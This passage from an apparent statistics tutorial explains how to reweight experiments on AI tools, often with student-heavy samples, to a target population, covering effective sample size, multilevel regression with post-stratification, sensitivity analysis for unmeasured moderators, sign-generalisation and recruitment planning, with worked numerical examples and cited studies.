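Researchers who suspect that students gain more than other adults can sometimes correct the estimate if some participants were not students. Take the invented tool from the opening section, which adds 12 points to students' scores and 2 to everyone else's. Suppose 200 people, 180 of them students, each work both with and without the tool, and individual gains again have a standard deviation of 15 points.

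A participant's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

| Group | Participants | Share of sample | Share of population | Weight | Participants × weight | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 180 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 20 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 180 | 2 |

The weighted average is (20 × 12 + 180 × 2) ÷ 200 = 3 points, which is the true average. The unweighted average was 11.

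Each non-student now counts as much as 81 students, so the result depends almost entirely on 20 people. The effective sample size shows how much precision this costs:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is 200² ÷ (180 × 0.11² + 20 × 9²) = 40,000 ÷ 1,622, or about 25. Weighting changes the estimate from 11 points, give or take 2, to 3 points, give or take 6, so the researchers can no longer rule out that the tool has no effect. Surveys that start from a more representative sample lose much less precision. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) applies the same formula to a Pew survey of 5,410 American adults and gets an effective sample size of 3,993, or 74% of the original, compared with 12% here.

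Reweighting is still worthwhile here because it reduces the typical error, which combines bias and chance, from 8.1 points to 3.0. But if the two groups' gains differed by less than about 3.5 points, the unweighted average would have the smaller typical error, because reweighting would remove too little bias to make up for the lost precision. The researchers can't be sure the difference is larger than that, since this sample measures it only to within about 7 points.

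### When the weights give the wrong answer

For the weighted average to be right, the researchers must have measured the traits that moderate the effect and know how common those traits are in the target population. Overlap must also hold. Even then, they must assume that, among people with the same measured traits, joining the study is unrelated to how much a person gains. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) calls the equivalent assumption in surveys non-testable, because the sample contains no information about people who didn't join.

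If people over 60 make up 30% of the target population but none took part, their weight would be 0.3 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Broad age bands can hide this problem. If the oldest band is "45 and over", the weights can be calculated, but participants aged 45 to 60 are standing in for people of 80. That is doubtful in a study of chatbots, because Pew found that use falls sharply among the oldest adults.

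The researchers could limit their conclusion to adults under 60 or give a range. If the weighted gain among younger adults is 6 points, and the gain among people over 60 could be from −10 to +10, the population average lies between 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 points and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2. That range may be narrow enough for some decisions.

An unrecorded moderator is harder to notice, because the weighted average looks normal. Suppose the tool's benefit to non-students depends on whether they check the AI's answers. Those who check gain 4 points, and those who don't lose 4. Of the 20 non-students in the sample, 15 check, perhaps because they work at the university, so the group gains 2 points on average. In the population, only a quarter of non-students check, so they lose 2 points on average. Students make up 10% of the population and gain 12 points, so the population average is 0.1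 × 12 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.6. Reweighting the sample by student status gives 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3, which has the wrong sign.

If the researchers had recorded checking, they would still need to know how common it is among non-students, which censuses don't record. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) addresses cases where a trial records a moderator but the population data do not. In the example, the researchers could try different rates of checking. If half of non-students check, the population gains 1.2 points on average, and if three quarters do, it gains 3. The average is positive as long as more than a third of them check. A short survey might settle whether they do, without another experiment.

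People sometimes stay out of a study because of the effect it measures, as when METR lost developers who did not want to work without AI. Weighting by age or years of experience would correct for this only if, among developers of the same age and experience, those who took part and those who stayed out gained equally from AI.

### Regression for groups with few participants

The example has only two groups. A more realistic study might weight by five age bands, four levels of education, sex, and three levels of chatbot use, which makes 120 combinations. With 200 participants, there would be fewer than two people per combination on average, and many combinations would be empty.

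The usual remedy is *multilevel regression with post-stratification*, often shortened to MRP. Post-stratification alone means estimating the effect in each group and then averaging the groups according to their shares of the population, which is the sum of p × t from the bias formula. MRP adds a statistical model:

1. Fit a regression that predicts a person's score from their traits and from whether they had the AI tool.
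2. For every combination of traits, predict the score with and without the tool, and subtract to get the gain.
3. Average these gains, weighting each combination by its share of the population.

The model is "multilevel" because it treats the groups as related. It moves the estimate for a small group towards the value predicted from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. In the simplest version, the group's own data get a weight of n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of people in the group and k is the variance of individual gains divided by the variance of true gains between groups. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 15 points and the groups' true gains a standard deviation of 5, k is 15² ÷ 5² = 9. Suppose a group's participants gain 20 points on average and the predicted gain is 5. The estimate is then 7.7 points if the group has two people and 17.7 if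 it has fifty.

MRP requires the full joint distribution of the traits in the population, as *Bounding MrP* (2026) explains. For example, the researcher has to know how many adults are both over 60 and without a degree, not just how many are in each group. According to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), the method also depends on traits that strongly predict the outcome. In an experiment, the traits have to predict the gain, and a trait such as sex may do little to predict that.

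The method will also produce an estimate for people over 60 when the sample has none, by extending the trend among younger participants. Readers can't tell from the final average how much of it comes from the model rather than from participants. "Doubly robust" methods offer some protection against a wrong model, because they combine a model of who takes part with a model of the outcome and need only one of the two to be right. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review, notes that nobody has shown MRP to have this property. Doubly robust methods don't help with an unrecorded moderator either.

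### How strong would a missing moderator have to be?

Researchers can't rule out a moderating trait that they never measured, but they can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how much it would have to matter to change their conclusion. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) describes the bias as "strength × imbalance". Strength is how much the trait changes the gain, and imbalance is how far the trait's share in the reweighted sample differs from its share in the population.

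The reweighted estimate in the example is 3 points, so the two must multiply to 3 to bring it down to zero.

| The trait changes the gain by | Gap between sample and population needed to cancel the effect |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 60 percentage points |
| 10 points | 30 percentage points |
| 20 points | 15 percentage points |

The unrecorded checking habit changed the gain by 8 points, and the share of people with the habit differed by 45 percentage points between the sample and the target population. Accounting for that difference lowered the estimated gain by 3.6 points (8 × 0.45), which turned a small benefit into a small harm.

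A reader also needs to know which rows are plausible. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) proposes a formal way of using the measured traits as a benchmark. In a rough version for the example, student status changes the gain by 10 points and the original gap was 80 percentage points, so the bias is 8 points. A missing trait only three eighths as important as student status could cancel the corrected estimate. If the researchers can think of such a trait, as they probably can for AI use, they should not claim that the tool helps the public. This calculation also leaves out chance, which alone puts zero within the margin of error.

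### What reweighting recovers in practice

The best test of reweighting is to reweight one study to match the participants of another and see whether the results then agree. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, did this with two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The two projects together covered 680 studies at 65 sites and tested 25 hypotheses.

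For each pair of sites, they pretended to know the full results at one and only the participants' characteristics at the other. They adjusted for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, then calculated a range that should contain the second site's result 95% of the time if those traits explained all the differences between the sites.

The ranges contained the actual result less often than that. Sometimes they did worse than unadjusted ranges, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates weren't reliably closer to the second site's result either. Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from outside psychology, where Lu and colleagues found that differences in participants' traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites in welfare-to-work experiments. Kern and colleagues did find that adjusted estimates were right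 on average across many sites, but errors that cancel out across sites can still be large at the one workplace an employer cares about.

Reweighting also changes little when an effect is about the same for everyone. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, reanalysed an experiment in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people among voters in Miami-Dade County. When they adjusted the sample to match all adults in Florida, the estimated effects stayed similar at every follow-up over three months, though they were less precise.

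Jin and colleagues suggest also using the measured traits to predict how large the unexplained difference might be. At their sites, the unexplained difference was usually no larger than the measured one, once they had put both on a common scale. They measure the gap between two sites by taking the difference in each trait in standard deviations, squaring these differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. If four traits differ by 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations, the result is 0.27. If individual gains vary by 15 points, the margin on either side of the corrected estimate is then about 0.27 × 15 = 4 points. Ranges calculated this way contained the actual result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses.

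They warn that this may not work when one study recruits university students and the other only middle-aged people, because the pattern arises from many small, accidental differences between sites. If the students' average age is 21, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and the average American adult is 48, the two groups differ by 13.5 standard deviations. Replacing the example's 0.2 with 13.5 gives a margin of about 100 points on a 100-point test.

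Some of the unexplained differences may come from the setting rather than the people. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) study microcredit experiments (small loans to poor households) in several countries, where interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differed. To predict the effect in Bosnia from six other countries, they had at most five independent comparisons for nine features of the lending environment. More participants would make each country's result more precise but would not add a comparison.

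Student experiments have this problem in an extreme form, since most take place at one university. In an invented example, a tool adds 3 points at a university with no AI training and no strict time limit, and 4.2 points at a university with both. An office has AI training but no strict time limit. The two experiments alone can't show how much the tool will add there, because training could account for all of the extra 1.2 points or none of them, or it could add 5 points while the time limit takes away 3.8. If researchers assume that neither feature changes the gain by more than 1 point, the office's gain must lie between 3.2 and 4.0. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each one changes the range.

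### Studies of AI users that reweighted their results

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants, recruited through Prolific in June 2026, and reported the results under several sets of weights. No census counts AI users, so Zou estimated their age and education mix by combining census data with Pew's figures on how many people in each group use AI.

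| Weighted to match | Effective sample size | ChatGPT is main assistant | Gemini is main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unweighted) | 1,999 | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| AI users by age and education | About 1,800 | 58.2% | 25.4% |
| AI users by age, education and industry | About 1,320 | 58.0% | 25.2% |
| The general adult population | About 620 | 52.0% | 30.5% |

Weighting the sample to match AI users hardly changed the results, but weighting it to match the general population moved ChatGPT's share more than six points from Zou's preferred figure and removed most of the precision. Zou considers the general population the wrong target because the sample contains only people who already use AI. Weighting it to resemble all adults gives more influence to older and less educated users, who differ from their non-user counterparts, whom the survey left out.

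*Weight a Minute* (2025) also reports that, in medical trials, weighting to an unsuitable target population sometimes produced more bias than not weighting.

Two other studies also found that reweighting changed their results only slightly. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey in Italy, weighted its respondents by gender, age and region. Most of the main figures moved by less than two percentage points. The largest shifts, between three and four points, were in how different income groups divided their use between work and personal life. The researchers reported the unweighted results. But about 80% of the respondents used chatbots, and weighting by these three traits cannot correct for a survey that attracts people interested in AI.

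*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had better data for reweighting, because the researchers knew the field, career length, publications, citations and earlier involvement with AI of everyone they had contacted, including people who never replied. Reweighting the respondents to match this full list left the main results essentially unchanged. The researchers also limited the most extreme weights, a common compromise between bias and precision. In the two-group example, cutting the non-students' weight from 9 to 3 would change the estimate from 3 points to 4.5, raise the effective sample size from 25 to 35, and reduce the typical error only from 3.0 to 2.9.

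Reweighting changed the results much more in *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), which analyses chatbot records rather than an experiment. Economists use conversation logs to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then test whether exposed occupations have lost jobs. Computing and mathematical occupations produce 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but make up 3.4% of American employment. Dividing the employment share by the conversation share gives a weight of 0.11, the same as for the students in the example. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and produce 0.7% of conversations, so their weight is about 13.

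After Yin and Ogut reweighted the logs to match the workforce, the estimated link between exposure and employment shrank by 93% for Claude and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For Microsoft Copilot, whose users are closer to the overall workforce, it shrank by 42% and remained significant. The reweighting corrects for which occupations use the tool, but not for any differences in tasks between workers who use it and colleagues who don't.

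None of these four studies started from a student sample, so they don't show how well reweighting would correct one. The scientists' and Italian results may be reassuring because those samples were already close to their targets in the traits used for weighting. The Claude logs were about as lopsided as a typical student sample might be, and reweighting them removed almost the entire estimate.

Having too many graduates is a milder problem than having too many students, and correcting it by reweighting loses little precision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,510 Americans on Prolific made economic decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the country on sex and race, but 58.7% had degrees, compared with 33.6% of adults. Weighting by education would give each graduate a weight of 0.57 and everyone else 1.61, leaving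 an effective sample size of about 1,200.

### Generalising only the direction

Researchers who can't estimate the size of an effect in the population may still be able to establish its direction. Egami and Hartman call this *sign-generalisation*, and it needs weaker assumptions than reweighting. The researchers deliberately include groups in which they expect the effect to be unusually large or small, and assume that the average effect in the target population lies between the smallest and largest group effects. Under that assumption, a tool that helps every group also helps the population on average.

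Researchers can test how many groups a tool helps without knowing what share of the population each group makes up. Suppose they test a writing tool on students, office workers and people over 60, and get one-sided p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.04. Each is the probability of seeing a gain at least as large as the one observed in that group if the tool didn't help. Egami and Hartman's method multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. The results, 0.003, 0.04 and 0.04, are the p-values for the claims that the tool helps at least one group, at least two, and all three. If the original p-value for people over 60 had been 0.3, the researchers could still claim that the tool helps at least two of the groups, but not that it helps the public.

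Reweighting fails if the researchers leave out the people the tool harms. Students and office workers could both gain while people who copy the AI's mistakes lose enough to make the population average negative. Reweighting also needs enough people in each group. For the invented tool that gives non-students 2 points, a study would need about 350 non-students to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain is above zero, and 20 would almost certainly be too few.

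### Planning for a later correction

Most of these problems are much easier to prevent than to repair. If a researcher has 180 students and 20 non-students and can afford 40 more participants, recruiting only students would leave the effective sample size at 25, while recruiting only non-students would raise it to 74. A small second sample of non-students can therefore be worth its higher price per person, especially if the researcher recruits the people who would otherwise get the largest weights.

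Recruiting each group separately keeps the people who are easiest to find from filling the sample. For *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that advises German voters, the researchers posted six tasks on Prolific, one for each combination of sex and education level. This limited the imbalance but didn't remove it, as 48% of the 331 participants still had a degree and only 37% were women. If an experiment assigns each person to only one condition, the AI and comparison groups should both include enough of every type of person. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial with 1,298 British adults in which the researchers matched each condition separately to the country's demographics.

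Likely moderators in AI studies include age, education, chatbot use and the habit of checking answers. Recording them takes a few minutes per participant, and researchers should do it before the experiment so that using the tool can't change participants' responses. If researchers copy a question's wording from a probability survey such as Pew's, they can also use that survey's results as the population shares for the weights.

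The second sample should do the same tasks with the same version of the tool. If the students work in a supervised room and the others at home, a difference between the groups could come from the setting. Assigning a random third of the students to work at home would show how much the setting matters for students, though the other participants might respond to it differently.

Researchers who cannot collect a second sample can limit their question to students. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a study in which people used a chatbot for two weeks, defined its target population as college students in the United States because it could pay only $15 an hour. It balanced invitations by gender and political views, and the 38 people who finished came from 11 colleges and included 17 liberals, 10 moderates and 11 conservatives. Such a sample is too small for precise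 estimates, but its political variety would let a researcher reweight it to match American students if political views turned out to matter.
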